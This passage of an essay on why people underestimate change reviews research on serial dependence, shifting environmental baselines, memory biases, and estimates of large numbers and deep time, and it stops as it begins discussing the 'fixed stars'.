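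Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, linked this kind of blindness to the influence of the past on perception. Their participants watched a cartoon couch change colour for up to 40 seconds, moving at most 60 degrees around a 360-degree colour wheel. In one experiment, 78% of the 198 participants said they hadn't noticed any change. When asked about the couch's colour while it was still on the screen, people chose colours that were on average 18 degrees behind the true one. The error grew the longer they had watched. After 40 seconds, their answers best matched the couch's colour from about 27 seconds earlier, compared with 13 seconds earlier in a similar experiment with different colours.

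### Seeing wrongly or answering wrongly

These errors could arise in at least two ways. The father might see his daughter as shorter than she is, or he might see her correctly but give the wrong answer because he remembers an earlier height.

Manassi and Whitney argue that the error is in what people see. Their participants had never judged a face in the experiment before, so they had no previous answer to repeat. This is good evidence against *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response* (2024), which treats the effect as a pull towards a person's last answer, but weaker evidence against the idea that memory is responsible. In *Serial dependence is absent at the time of perception*, Bliss, Sun and D'Esposito (2017) found no pull when people responded immediately, but it appeared and grew when they had to hold what they had seen in memory. In *Laws of concatenated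 perception*, Pascucci and colleagues (2019) propose that vision itself exaggerates differences from the recent past, while decisions are biased towards it.

Frey and Whitney tried to separate the explanations by suddenly replacing the couch with a boat of the same colour. The average error fell from 18 degrees to about 6. They take this as confirmation of serial dependence, which is known to weaken when one object replaces another. But someone who answers from memory would also do better with the boat, because she may have decided half a minute ago that the couch was green but has no such belief about the boat. Among people who noticed no change in the couch, the colour they chose hardly depended on how far the couch's colour had changed. This looks more like holding on to the first colour than blending each moment with the last.

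Both explanations may be partly right, and Manassi and Whitney accept that memory and decisions can also produce serial dependence. The memory explanation matters more for long-run change, because nobody can see 1990 while judging the present.

### Why the bias usually helps

A pull towards the past makes people wrong about things that change, but it can still make them more accurate overall. Cicchini and colleagues give a formula for how much weight a person should put on the previous glimpse of something to keep the total error as small as possible:

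weight on the previous glimpse = current noise variance ÷ (previous noise variance + current noise variance + squared difference between the two)

Suppose a man judges the tilt of a picture on a wall from two glimpses, each with a typical error of 2 degrees. If the picture hasn't moved, he should give both glimpses equal weight, which reduces his typical error to 1.4 degrees. If it has slipped by 2 degrees between the glimpses, he should give the earlier one a third of the weight. This biases his answer by two-thirds of a degree towards the old tilt, but his typical error, including the bias, is 1.6 degrees, which is still less than the 2 degrees he would get by ignoring the earlier glimpse.

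If a picture slips by 20 degrees between two glimpses, the earlier glimpse should get only about 1% of the weight, and the viewer will see the new tilt almost exactly. If it slipped the same 20 degrees in ten small steps, the previous glimpse would pull the viewer's judgement towards the earlier tilt each time.

The bias is useful because most differences between one glimpse and the next are noise. Shadows move across a couch, people blink and turn their heads, and a cloud covers the sun, but couches very rarely change colour. Someone who took every flicker for a real change would constantly be wrong. But the bias also makes people slow to notice when a couch does change colour.

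### From seconds to decades

Cicchini and colleagues suggest that the pull could build up over months or years. A person with an eating disorder who looks in the mirror every day might blend yesterday's body with today's and not realise how much weight she has lost. They offer the same explanation for why people don't notice a friend ageing until they find an old photograph. They also say that laboratory experiments may grossly underestimate the effect.

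This is speculation, and there are reasons to doubt it. Manassi and Whitney tested gaps of up to 15 seconds, and Frey and Whitney estimated that the effect lasts roughly 20 seconds. Replacing a couch with a boat was enough to remove most of the error, and the father sees thousands of other things between one breakfast and the next.

Blending by itself also can't hide much steady change. Suppose the father sees each morning an even mixture of his daughter's true height and the height he saw the day before. If she grows at a steady rate, his impression settles one day's growth behind. Even if yesterday's impression had 99% of the weight, the lag would settle at 99 days, far too little to hide ten years of growth. In Frey and Whitney's experiments, the error was still growing after 40 seconds, so we can't tell from them where it would have settled.

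A better explanation is that the father sees his daughter's height almost correctly every day but never compares it with her height a year ago. The experiments by Simons and colleagues support this more directly, since people who watched for colour changes did worse than people who had to compare before and after. A child grows too slowly for anyone to see it happen, so people can notice the growth only by comparing. The father's pencil mark lets him compare, as closing her eyes did for the woman in the pilot study. This reasoning should hold for anything people can look at, including a street or a coastline, over any number of years.

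Evidence from perception applies less well to most of what people mean by historical change. People can't see world output or life expectancy directly, so they learn about them from memory, records and other people, each with its own errors. Studies of how people judge weather and nature over years are therefore more relevant than experiments with films of a face. The slow-motion prior is only an analogy here, because it concerns how fast an image moves across a person's view. Serial dependence is also little more than an analogy until someone shows that it lasts for months.

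The arithmetic of noise does carry over as advice for an economist with unreliable yearly figures, who should also average them and distrust small changes. But unlike the father, she still has the figures from 1950 and can compare them with today's. If she thinks the economy has hardly changed, the limits of perception don't explain her mistake.

Researchers could test whether serial dependence contributes to static-world intuition by comparing individuals. Weiss and colleagues similarly predicted, within vision, that people who greatly underestimate the speed of faint patterns should also be more prone to the other illusions their model explains. An experimenter could measure how strongly each person's judgements of a changing face lean towards the past, then ask the same people how much their town has changed in 20 years and check the answers against photographs. If serial dependence contributes,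 the people whose judgements lean most towards the past should underestimate the town's change most.

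## How the reference point moves within a life and between generations

The father's pencil mark is useful because it doesn't move. Few people have a fixed record like it for the weather, the birds in the garden or the fish in a bay, so they compare the present with what they remember or have heard. That baseline can also move, though over years rather than the seconds involved in serial dependence.

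### How soon unusual weather seems usual

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how fast people's baseline for temperature moves. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They compared each week's temperature with the county's 1981–1990 average for that time of year. People posted more about a given temperature when it was unusual for the place and season.

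Some counties had warmed since the 1980s and others had not, and the change also varied with the season. Moore and colleagues used these differences to test whether people stop mentioning an unusual temperature after several years of it, and found that they quickly do. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C colder than the old average at first brought extra posts, but after about five years of such cold it no longer did. Weather from two to eight years earlier reduced the response, and weather from two to four years earlier reduced it most. The response faded even faster in hot, humid weeks, although that estimate is less precise.

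Moore and colleagues turned this into a formula for the baseline:

baseline = w₂ × temperature 2 years ago + w₃ × temperature 3 years ago + … + w₈ × temperature 8 years ago

The weights, w₂ to w₈, add up to 1. If they were all equal, the baseline would be five years old on average. In a town that warms steadily by 0.04°C a year, the current year would then be 0.2°C warmer than the baseline. Fifty years later the town would be 2°C warmer, but the gap would still be 0.2°C. Ordinary year-to-year differences are easily large enough to hide that gap. Moore and colleagues applied their own weights to 40 simulations of the American climate under very high emissions. The country became far hotter by 2100, yet on average 26% of years were cooler than the moving baseline.

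Moore and colleagues tested whether people stop mentioning unusual temperatures because they have adapted, for example by buying better coats, and are no longer bothered. They measured how positive or negative the wording was in posts that did not mention weather. Unusual cold in cold weeks and unusual heat in hot, humid weeks still made the wording more negative after five to ten years. By this measure, people still minded the weather after they had stopped remarking on it.

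Posts are a better measure of what people think worth saying than of what they believe. A woman in Ohio may stop posting about mild winters and still remember that the river used to freeze when she was a girl. People who use Twitter and share their location are also not a random sample of Americans. Media organisations wrote less than 5% of the posts, but news reports may have influenced what everyone else wrote about.

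Moore and colleagues studied only average temperatures, and they suggest that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and fires. People do seem to notice extreme heat, at least a little. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* surveyed 1,605 people and found that those who had experienced more record-breaking hot days rated the daytime heat of 2022 as worse compared with earlier years. But ten extra record days raised the rating by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale and had no clear effect on belief in climate change.

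### Temperatures and frozen lakes

The form of a record also affects how much change people see in it. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told participants about the fictional town of Townsville, which had cold winters and a lake for skating. Some participants saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze each year over the same period. Liu and colleagues made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

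The 766 people in the analysis rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. The average was 7.5 for those who saw the lake graph and 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. People who saw the lake graph also thought the temperature had changed more than the other group did, though they had not seen any temperatures.

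Liu and colleagues think the lake graph creates an illusion of a sudden shift. In a second experiment, 73% of people who saw a lake graph said it contained a point where the pattern changed markedly, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. Neither graph contained such a point, because both came from a steady trend. People who thought they saw one also rated the effect of climate change higher.

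On a graph of winter temperatures, the points scatter by several degrees, so a slow rise is hard to tell from ordinary variation. A graph of whether a lake froze each winter has only two values. Most of the marks are at "froze" in the early years and at "did not freeze" in the later ones, which creates the illusion that the lake switched at some point in between.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how likely each year was to be the point of a sudden shift, given the data. For the lake, the probability tended to gather on a few years, while for temperatures it spread out more evenly. The temperatures also produced sharper peaks when the calculation assumed less scatter than they really had. But the calculation compared possible sudden shifts only with each other, not with a gradual trend. So it is better at explaining why people agreed on when the lake changed than why they thought the change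 was sudden.

To test whether people were just sadder about the skating, Liu and colleagues replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with "below 29°F" and "above 29°F". The duller labels lowered the ratings when the trend was unclear, but made little difference when it was clear. Adding a trend line to the temperature graph did not remove the gap between the groups either.

These results don't show that the people who saw temperatures underestimated the change, since there is no correct score for how much climate change has affected Townsville. The lake graph led more people to see a break that wasn't there. A yes-or-no record can also hide a change completely. If a lake's winters warm from −15°C to −8°C but the lake still freezes every year, the graph will be a flat line.

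Participants also saw 80 years of data in one sitting, whereas people in Moore and colleagues' study lived through their winters one at a time. Nobody has tested whether they would get used to a lake that no longer froze. For someone whose idea of a normal winter comes from the past few years, the more important feature of either graph may be that it shows 1939 and 2019 together.

### Each generation's starting point

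Shifting baseline syndrome is the gradual change in what people accept as a normal environment as they lose knowledge of earlier conditions. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named it in a one-page essay in 1995. The ecologists Soga and Gaston write in *Shifting baseline syndrome* that Pauly observed that fishers and marine scientists tend to treat the fish stocks they found at the start of their careers as untouched, and judge later losses against them.

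Suppose a bay holds 1,000 tonnes of fish and loses a third of its remaining stock during each of three successive scientists' careers. The stock falls to 667 tonnes during the first career, 444 during the second, and 296 during the third. Each scientist can correctly report a loss of one-third, but over the three careers the bay loses 70% of its fish.

The psychologist Peter Kahn described much the same process as *environmental generational amnesia*, in which each generation becomes used to the environment it grows up in. In a 2009 paper, Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished this from personal amnesia. In the example, the second scientist has generational amnesia if nobody told him about the 1,000 tonnes, and the first has personal amnesia if she retires believing that the bay always held about 667.

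In a survey, generational amnesia makes older and younger people disagree about how much has changed, while personal amnesia makes them agree. They agree because the older people have forgotten the earlier conditions, which the younger people never experienced. If people judged everything by a baseline as recent as the one Moore and colleagues found for temperature, a woman of 70 and her grandson of 20 would have the same idea of what is normal.

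Papworth and colleagues set two conditions for showing that a baseline has shifted. The environment must have changed, and the differences in what people perceive must fit that change. Otherwise, an old man's stories of enormous fish could be untrue.

Fishery resources in the upper Gulf of California have declined by at least 60% in 50 years, and younger fishers there named only about a quarter as many depleted species and fishing sites as older ones did. This fits both conditions, but the young fishers may have been right about everything they had seen. A man of 25 has lived through less of the decline than a man of 70. The younger man is mistaken only if he assumes the gulf was in its natural state when he first fished there.

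Soga and Gaston describe ponderosa pine forests in Arizona that have become much denser, rather than poorer, because people have kept fire out of them for about a century. When researchers asked about plans to thin the forests, people living nearby were less likely to agree. The researchers inferred that these residents had got used to dense forest and had trouble seeing a thinned one as healthy. The residents may also have had other reasons, such as a dislike of deliberate fires near their homes.

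Scientific records don't always solve the problem, because they often start late. Most schemes for monitoring European wildlife began near the end of the twentieth century, when human pressure on wildlife was already more than half what it is now. On the Dogger Bank, a shallow part of the North Sea that people have fished since before the sixteenth century, managers have set conservation targets using only present-day data.

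### How common the pattern is

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviews 73 studies that compared the perceptions of people of different ages or with different amounts of experience. The studies covered 30 countries and contained 77 measures, about four-fifths of which came from people such as farmers and fishers, whose work depends directly on nature.

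The studies differed too much for Soga and Gaston to average their results, so they used vote counting. For each study, they recorded whether older people had the higher baseline, which usually meant that older people reported more decline, and ignored the size and statistical significance of the difference.

| Subject | Measures | Older people's baseline higher | Unclear | Younger people's baseline higher |
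|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of natural resources, mainly fish | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 |

Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, or 86%. Chance alone would give about half. With the unclear results included, the figure is 71% overall and 57% for climate change.

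The differences varied greatly in size. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who thought water had become dirtier and scarcer was more than 70% lower in younger generations than in older ones. In Italy, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest. Other studies, including one in south-west Nigeria, found almost no difference. A vote count gives all of these equal weight, so it is good evidence that the pattern is common but poor evidence of how strong it usually is.

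Soga and Gaston suggest several reasons why the pattern is clearer for fish than for climate. Fish stocks have fallen steeply, and farmers in poor countries may watch the weather closely at any age because their crops depend on it. Fisheries researchers have also often set out to find age differences, and may not have published studies that found none. The results of Moore and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that if people adjust to new temperatures within a few years, growing old will not give them a much older baseline for the weather. This is only a possibility, since African farmers may well remember rainfall better than American Twitter users remember past temperatures.

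A study that finds no age difference is hard to interpret. da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, interviewed people in two Brazilian communities, one beside a badly damaged forest and one beside a protected forest. They asked whether each of ten native medicinal trees had become more or less available since the person's childhood or first contact with it. They expected older and younger people to disagree more beside the damaged forest, but perceptions of change were fairly similar across age groups.

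Young people there may have learned about the old forest from their grandparents, their grandparents may have forgotten it, or most of the damage may have happened recently enough for everyone to see it. da Silva and colleagues also asked people which medicinal uses of the plants they had learned from or taught to others. They used the answers to build networks linking age groups to plants, and found that the networks beside the protected forest were potentially better able to withstand losses. This supports the idea that communities can pass on a baseline, but it can't show that the baseline is accurate.

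### Whether the old remember correctly

The main objection to this research is that older people may report more change because they misremember the past, which researchers call a memory illusion. Soga and Gaston think this had little influence on their results, because almost all the studies took place where the environment really was getting worse. That is a good reason to doubt that older people imagined the decline, but they could still have exaggerated it. For example, if a bay has lost half its fish, an old fisher who puts the loss at nine-tenths is about as wrong as a young fisher who puts it at a tenth.

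Records of the bay could distinguish between the explanations. If the old fisher's account matches the records and the young fisher's understates the change, the young have lost knowledge that the old still have. If the young fisher's account is close to the records and the old fisher's greatly overstates the change, memory illusion is more likely. If both understate the change, personal amnesia may be the reason. Most of the studies in the synthesis did not provide records detailed enough for this test.

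Whether people's perceptions of change match the records can also depend on the period chosen. *Perceptions of environmental changes among a climate-vulnerable population from Bangladesh* compared villagers' views of the previous 20 years with temperature data. From 2001 to 2020 the local trend was downward, at 0.036°C a year, because the first of those decades was extraordinarily hot. From 1951 to 2020 the trend was upward, at 0.006°C a year. A villager who said it had become warmer would therefore be wrong about the 20 years in the question, even though the area had warmed since 1951.

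Age may also matter because learning takes time. Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, reviewed 84 studies of what people of different ages know about plants. They counted 54% of the studies as evidence of a shifting baseline because younger people knew less and there was some report that plants had become scarcer, but most of those reports were anecdotes. A grandmother may know more medicinal plants than her granddaughter because she has had 50 more years to learn them, and the granddaughter may catch up.

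All the studies in the 2024 synthesis questioned people of different ages at about the same time, so they can't rule this out. Researchers would need to return after 20 years to see whether the same people's baselines had changed and whether the new young adults started with a lower baseline than the previous group did. A quicker test is to compare people of the same age who have known a place for different lengths of time.

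*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) separated age from experience in this way, in a place where nature had declined and then partly recovered. Qunli New Town, in the Chinese city of Harbin, replaced a mostly rural area of farms, fishponds and marsh. The number of fish species in the nearby river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 in 2020, after the water became cleaner and people restocked the river. Gao and colleagues interviewed 42 people and then analysed 1,018 online survey responses, checking the answers against official records.

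The year when people first got to know the area predicted how much they knew about the local environment, but their age did not. In the fitted model, a person who got to know the area ten years later than an otherwise similar person would answer about 16% fewer questions correctly, and about 21% fewer of those about conditions before the development. People who were more interested in nature knew more. Those who got information from state-run television knew less about the past, and one bank clerk had heard on it that the river had never been seriously polluted this century.

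This is evidence against the idea that young people have poor baselines because they are young. It also shows that judging change requires knowing the present as well as the past. People who had often visited the old town knew less about the new one, apparently because some had no reason to go back. For example, an 88-year-old engineer who used to work at the pumping plant asked why he would return.

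Most people in the survey were right about the trends in green space, water quality and fish. Those who had known the area before 2009 and got a trend wrong tended to say that things had simply improved, leaving out the decline. Gao and colleagues class this as personal amnesia. Some of these mistakes may be milder than amnesia, since a man who arrived in 2005 had seen a few years of decline and more than a decade of recovery, and "improved" is a fair summary of that. People can misjudge a recovery as well as a loss. They will underestimate what the clean-up achieved if they forget how bad the river was, and may think the clean-up is finished if they never knew about the 79 species.

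### Working out the past from the present

A 55-year-old electrician in Harbin confidently told an interviewer, "This place was empty with no nature and no people living all along," and he thought that was why the city had built there. The site had held a marsh and villages. He seems to have inferred its past from the new town in front of him, more than forgotten what was there.

The psychologist Michael Ross argued in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* (1989) that people often remember their earlier selves by starting from what they are like now and considering whether they have any reason to think they used to be different. Because people usually assume that their opinions and character are stable, they remember their earlier selves as much like their present ones. Ross drew on a study in which Americans stated their political views in 1973 and again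 in 1982. When they tried to recall their 1973 answers, their recollections were closer to their 1982 views than to what they had said in 1973.

Ross's theory also predicts that people will overestimate change when they expect it. In an experiment he ran with Michael Conway, students took a study skills course that did not improve their grades. Afterwards they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. They assumed that the course must have helped, and adjusted their memories to fit.

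If people remember their surroundings as Ross thinks they remember themselves, the same process could produce both personal amnesia and memory illusion. A fisher who assumes that the sea stays much the same will remember catches like today's, while one who has heard for years that the sea is emptying may remember bigger catches than he ever landed. False beliefs about how society has changed could distort memories of it in the same way. Ross's theory therefore supports static-world intuition only where people already assume stability, and using it to explain that assumption would be circular. It does help explain why the assumption survives, because the assumption has partly shaped the memories people check it against.

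People also misremember how surprising the past was. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it really was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. His participants read about a little-known early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then judged how likely each of four endings had been. Some were first told that a particular ending was the true one, and Fischhoff varied which one. These participants gave that ending a higher probability, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

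The participants had made no earlier forecast, but people who have made one make the same mistake. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events. Later they asked the students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

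Once people know an outcome, they easily think of facts that led to it, and facts that suggested a different outcome seem less important. A man who would have laughed in 1985 at the idea of carrying a telephone, a camera and an encyclopaedia in his pocket may now feel that it was obvious all along. If he remembers few surprises, he has little reason to expect more.

He might conclude that he is good at seeing change coming and make bold predictions about the next 40 years, rather than expect the world to stay as it is. Hindsight bias therefore better explains why people are too sure of their forecasts than why those forecasts would contain too little change.

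## How people picture very long spans of time

Family memories reach back about a century. To compare the present with anything much older, people have to rely on dates. In *deep time*, the span of geological and cosmic history, those dates run to millions and billions of years, and many people have trouble with numbers that large even when they don't measure time.

### A million and a billion

Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to mark where various numbers belong on a line running from a thousand on the left to a billion on the right. A million is a thousandth of a billion, so on a line one metre long it belongs a millimetre from the left. About half of the participants spaced the numbers correctly, and nearly all the others put a million about halfway along. The science writer Elizabeth Landau, in a Nautilus article on this research,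 puts the share who made this error at about 35%, so it was probably between a third and a half.

These people spaced the numbers evenly within each half of the line, so they weren't guessing. Landy and his colleagues think they treated "thousand, million, billion, trillion" as equal steps, like one, two, three, four. Landau reports that they were generally good at comparing 2 million with 800 million, but many treated 980 million and 2 billion as almost the same.

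Earlier theories predicted a different error, called logarithmic compression. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one thousand to ten thousand takes up as much room as the step from 100 million to a billion. A person who used such a scale would also put a million in the middle of this line. Other numbers distinguish the two errors better, as these positions show (in per cent of the way along the line):

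| Number | Correct | Equal steps between number words | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.05 | 25 | 45 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 million | 1 | 50 | 67 |
| 100 million | 10 | 55 | 83 |
| 500 million | 50 | 75 | 95 |

People who made the error in Landy's experiments followed the equal-steps pattern. Even answers that look logarithmic need not mean that people have a logarithmic scale in their heads. In *Knowledge on the line*, Chesney and Matthews (2013) got adults to give such answers by writing the numbers in unfamiliar formats, although adults can usually space numbers in that range evenly.

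Large numbers aren't always harder to place, either. In *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, people did as well on a number line up to 100 million as on one with much smaller numbers. They may have ignored the zeros, which works when every number is in millions, since 20 million out of 100 million is no harder than 20 out of 100. Landy's lines ran up to a billion, so people had to convert between number words such as "million" and "billion".

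The equal-steps error may affect people's opinions. In Landy's experiments, people who made it were more optimistic about largely ineffective policies in imaginary political scenarios. Someone who thinks of a million as halfway to a billion might be impressed by a government that has paid off a million pounds of a billion-pound debt. But the result is a correlation, and people who are careless with numbers may be careless about policies for other reasons.

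### The right order and the wrong intervals

Libarkin, Kurdziel and Anderson (2007), in *College student conceptions of geological time*, found that students had many of the same mistaken ideas about the Earth's formation and the appearance of life wherever they studied. They collected interviews, questionnaires and student-drawn timelines from four institutions, and compared the results with test answers from 43 institutions. Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley (2016), in *Dealing with Big Numbers*, cite this research as evidence that most students can put major geological events in order but don't understand how much time passed between them. The education researcher Roger Trend had earlier found that British primary teachers were also fairly good at putting events in order.

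Putting events in the right order is a weak test of whether someone knows how long ago they happened. A student can correctly order the Earth, life, dinosaurs and humans while believing that the first dinosaurs lived two billion years ago instead of 230 million. Resnick and colleagues review research showing that most high school students place the first dinosaurs too far back, while students tend to place the first life too recently. Answers to both questions can vary by more than two billion years, which is over 40% of the Earth's age.

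*Extreme Variability and Forward Telescoping in University Students' Estimates* reports that university students tended to date events in the history of life too close to the present. Survey researchers call this error forward telescoping and had already found it for events of the past 50 years. Across seven events, students with a stronger background in the subject were hardly more accurate, including the 19 who had taken a college course on evolution. Their answers spread over a somewhat smaller range, however.

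Forward telescoping doesn't explain why high school students put the first dinosaurs too early. The way researchers ask may matter. On a timeline, someone who is unsure may aim for the middle, which puts recent events too early and ancient ones too late. A person who names a number of years has no far end to avoid.

### Categories or compression

Resnick and colleagues explain many of these errors with the *category adjustment model*, which the psychologist Janellen Huttenlocher and others developed for memory. In this model, people remember both a rough value and the category it belongs to. When they are unsure of the value, they shift their estimate towards what is typical of the category.

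Suppose a student knows that life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, that humans appeared about 6 million years ago, and that dinosaurs came in between. His safest guess for dinosaurs is the midpoint, 1.75 billion years ago, which is about 1.5 billion years too early for the first ones. If he also knows that dinosaurs came after animals became common in the fossil record, around 542 million years ago, the midpoint moves to 274 million years ago. His guess is now only 44 million years too early, though he still knows only which events dinosaurs came between.

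Resnick and colleagues gave 80 American students lessons on geological time and on distances in space. The students then marked four events on a line that ran from the present to the formation of the Earth. They were generally accurate about when humans and life appeared. Most of the variation was in where they placed the appearance and disappearance of the dinosaurs, and they often put both in the middle of the line.

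Logarithmic compression explains only part of this result. On a logarithmic line that runs back from a million years ago, the dinosaurs would disappear about halfway along, close to where many students put them. But the first humans would be a fifth of the way along instead of almost at the start, and the first life would be at 97% instead of 76%. Students who placed humans and life correctly weren't using such a scale.

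Another common error fits either account. Some students crowded three or four of the events towards the formation of the Earth. Resnick and colleagues suggest that these students put everything that happened "really long ago" into a single category. A logarithmic scale starting one year ago would also crowd the events together, because all four would fall in the last third of the line. The starting point is arbitrary, since the present, at zero years, has no place on a logarithmic scale.

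Students also did better on multiple-choice questions when the options were named periods, such as the Triassic, rather than numbers of years. The category account predicts this, though a familiar name may just be easier to recognise than a number. Before the lessons, the students had also placed plain numbers on lines of up to 4.6 billion, and their accuracy did not predict how accurately they later placed the events. This is only a weak reason to doubt that trouble with large numbers is the main cause of errors about deep time, because the lessons could have hidden a connection.

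The evidence therefore favours categories only slightly, because Resnick and colleagues found the patterns by looking over the students' marks rather than by fitting both models to the data and comparing them. The two accounts are also partly compatible. A person may have separate categories for last week, their school days, their grandparents' youth and the Romans, but only one or two for everything before that. If they give each category about the same space on a timeline, the recent past will take up most of it, and the result will look compressed. In that case the categories would explain the compression, and learning more landmarks might improve the person's answers.

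### Learning deep time in steps

One lesson in the experiment used timelines to teach such landmarks. Students drew ten timelines, each one metre long. The first covered 20 years of personal history and the second a human lifespan of 75 years. Later ones covered American history, recorded history, human evolution and increasingly long geological periods, and the last covered all 4.6 billion years of Earth's history. On each new timeline, students calculated where all the earlier ones would begin.

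On the line for recorded history, which covers 5,512 years, a centimetre stands for 55 years and a human lifespan takes up 1.4 centimetres. On the final line, a centimetre stands for 46 million years, and all of recorded history takes up about a thousandth of a millimetre. Most lines cover no more than about 11 times as long as the one before, which is a small enough step to follow. The exception is the step from recorded history to human evolution, where the time covered grows more than a thousandfold.

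Other students learned the same periods by a more conventional method, matching slips of paper with names and dates and putting them in order. All the students then had a second lesson, on distances in space, by one of the two methods. Each lesson took about 45 minutes, and each of the four combinations of methods had 20 students.

Students who built scales for both time and distance placed the four events more accurately than those who only put things in order. Which combination of lessons students had accounted for about 12% of the variation in how accurately they dated events. But students who built timelines and then learned distances by ordering were not clearly better at dating events than those who used ordering throughout. One lesson may not be enough, or 20 students may be too few to show its effect.

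The method had a more consistent effect on how students placed numbers. When Resnick and colleagues told the students when something happened or how far away it was, and asked them to mark that number on a line of 4.6 billion, students who had used the method at least once did better than those who never had. They did no better on multiple-choice questions about deep time. The tests came straight after the lessons, so the experiment doesn't show how long the gains last.

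The best-known aid to picturing deep time is probably the Cosmic Calendar, which the astronomer Carl Sagan published in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977). He fitted the history of the universe, which he took to be 15 billion years, into one year. Each second stands for about 475 years, and recorded history begins about 12 seconds before midnight on 31 December. Bostrom's one-year Earth does the same with the shorter history of the Earth.

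No comparable study seems to have tested whether calendars like these improve people's estimates. Resnick and colleagues compared their method only with putting things in order, so their results don't show that it works better than a calendar. Some research suggests that familiar comparisons help with large numbers in general. Landau describes experiments in which Dan Goldstein, Jake Hofman and Pablo Barrio gave people comparisons for figures from the *New York Times*, such as that 300 million firearms is about one for every person in the United States. These comparisons helped people recall unfamiliar numbers, estimate ones they had not seen and notice errors.

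A calendar may be less helpful than that. To appreciate how brief 12 seconds is in a year, people need a feel for how long 31 million seconds is, since a year contains slightly more than that. Landau quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz's comparison, in which a million seconds is nearly 12 days and a billion is almost 32 years. This surprises people, which suggests that they have little idea how seconds add up. Someone who looks at Sagan's calendar will learn that humans arrived late, but may not grasp how late.

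### How far ahead people can imagine

People can't learn dates for most of the future, so they have to imagine it. Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006), in *Cognitive representations of the future*, surveyed 572 people from 24 countries online. When they heard the word "future", respondents thought of a time 15 years ahead on average, with a median of 10. Their ability to imagine the future went "dark" around 15 to 20 years ahead.

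Tonn and Conrad (2007), in *Thinking About the Future*, give more detail from the same survey. They asked how clearly people could imagine ten periods, from the coming year to more than 1,000 years ahead, and found that clarity fell steadily with distance. People could imagine the next two to five years clearly, but the picture became much less clear between 10 and 20 years ahead. People thought about the distant future less often than the near future, but worried about it more.

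The sample was not representative. Tonn and his colleagues sent the survey to their own email contacts and to mailing lists, and asked recipients to pass it on. Three-quarters of respondents were American, and nearly 45% had a postgraduate degree. They answered in early 2004, so the horizon may be different now.

An imagined future can also be clear but wrong. A woman who filled in the survey may have vividly pictured her life in 2009, with her job, her house and her children's ages all correct, but left out the smartphone. The survey measured how clear the future seemed to people, not how far ahead they could predict it accurately.

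### Length and change

Misjudging how long a period lasted is different from believing that little changed during it. One student may think the first dinosaurs lived two billion years ago and still know that continents have moved and whole groups of animals have died out since. Another may know the age of the Earth to the nearest ten million years, yet wrongly imagine that it has had forests and large animals for most of that time.

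Underestimating how long ago something happened could even make the world seem less static. Someone who knows roughly how much life has changed since the last dinosaurs died, but thinks they died 6.5 million years ago rather than about 65 million, would fit the same change into a tenth of the time and conclude that life changes ten times faster than it does. Forward telescoping supports static-world intuition only if people also underestimate the amount of change, and the studies of dates don't show whether they do.

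No study seems to have measured both errors, misjudging durations and underestimating change, in the same people. In *College students' temporal magnitude recognition ability*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2011) asked whether a single ability lies behind recognising times as different as the tidal cycle and the age of the Sun, but they looked only at duration. *College Student Conceptions about Changes to Earth and Life over Time* comes closer. It explored how American and German students think about large changes to the Earth and to life, and how their ideas relate to their understanding of geology and evolution. Its stated aims did not include testing whether students who make one error also make the other.

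The survey offers some evidence that people who cannot clearly picture the future can still expect it to differ from the present. Few respondents could imagine the distant future clearly, but they generally agreed that humankind's future would be "radically different from today", and about 45% thought that humans would become extinct. A slim majority did not expect their own futures to be radically different. But the statement about humankind gave no date, so a person could agree with it while thinking of the year 3000 and still expect 2030 to be much like 2004.

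## Static assumptions in astronomy, geology and biology

Astronomers, geologists and biologists have at various times treated the stars, the universe, the continents and species as fixed, though all of these change. Scientists keep records and check each other's work, which should make them harder to fool about change than most people, so these cases look like static-world intuition in trained observers. But a scientist may also call something fixed because nobody can yet measure how it changes, or because the accepted theory offers no way for it to change. What scientists measured and what changed their minds can help distinguish these reasons.

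### The fixed stars

Around 130 BC the Greek astronomer Hipparchus argued that astronomers needed proof before they called the stars fixed. Verbunt and van der Sluys (2019), in *Why Halley did not discover proper motion and why Cassini did*, describe how he picked out patterns in which a small shift would be easy to spot, such as stars in a straight line, and compared them with what Timocharis had seen a century and a half earlier. He found no change, and about 280 years later Ptolemy confirmed his result.

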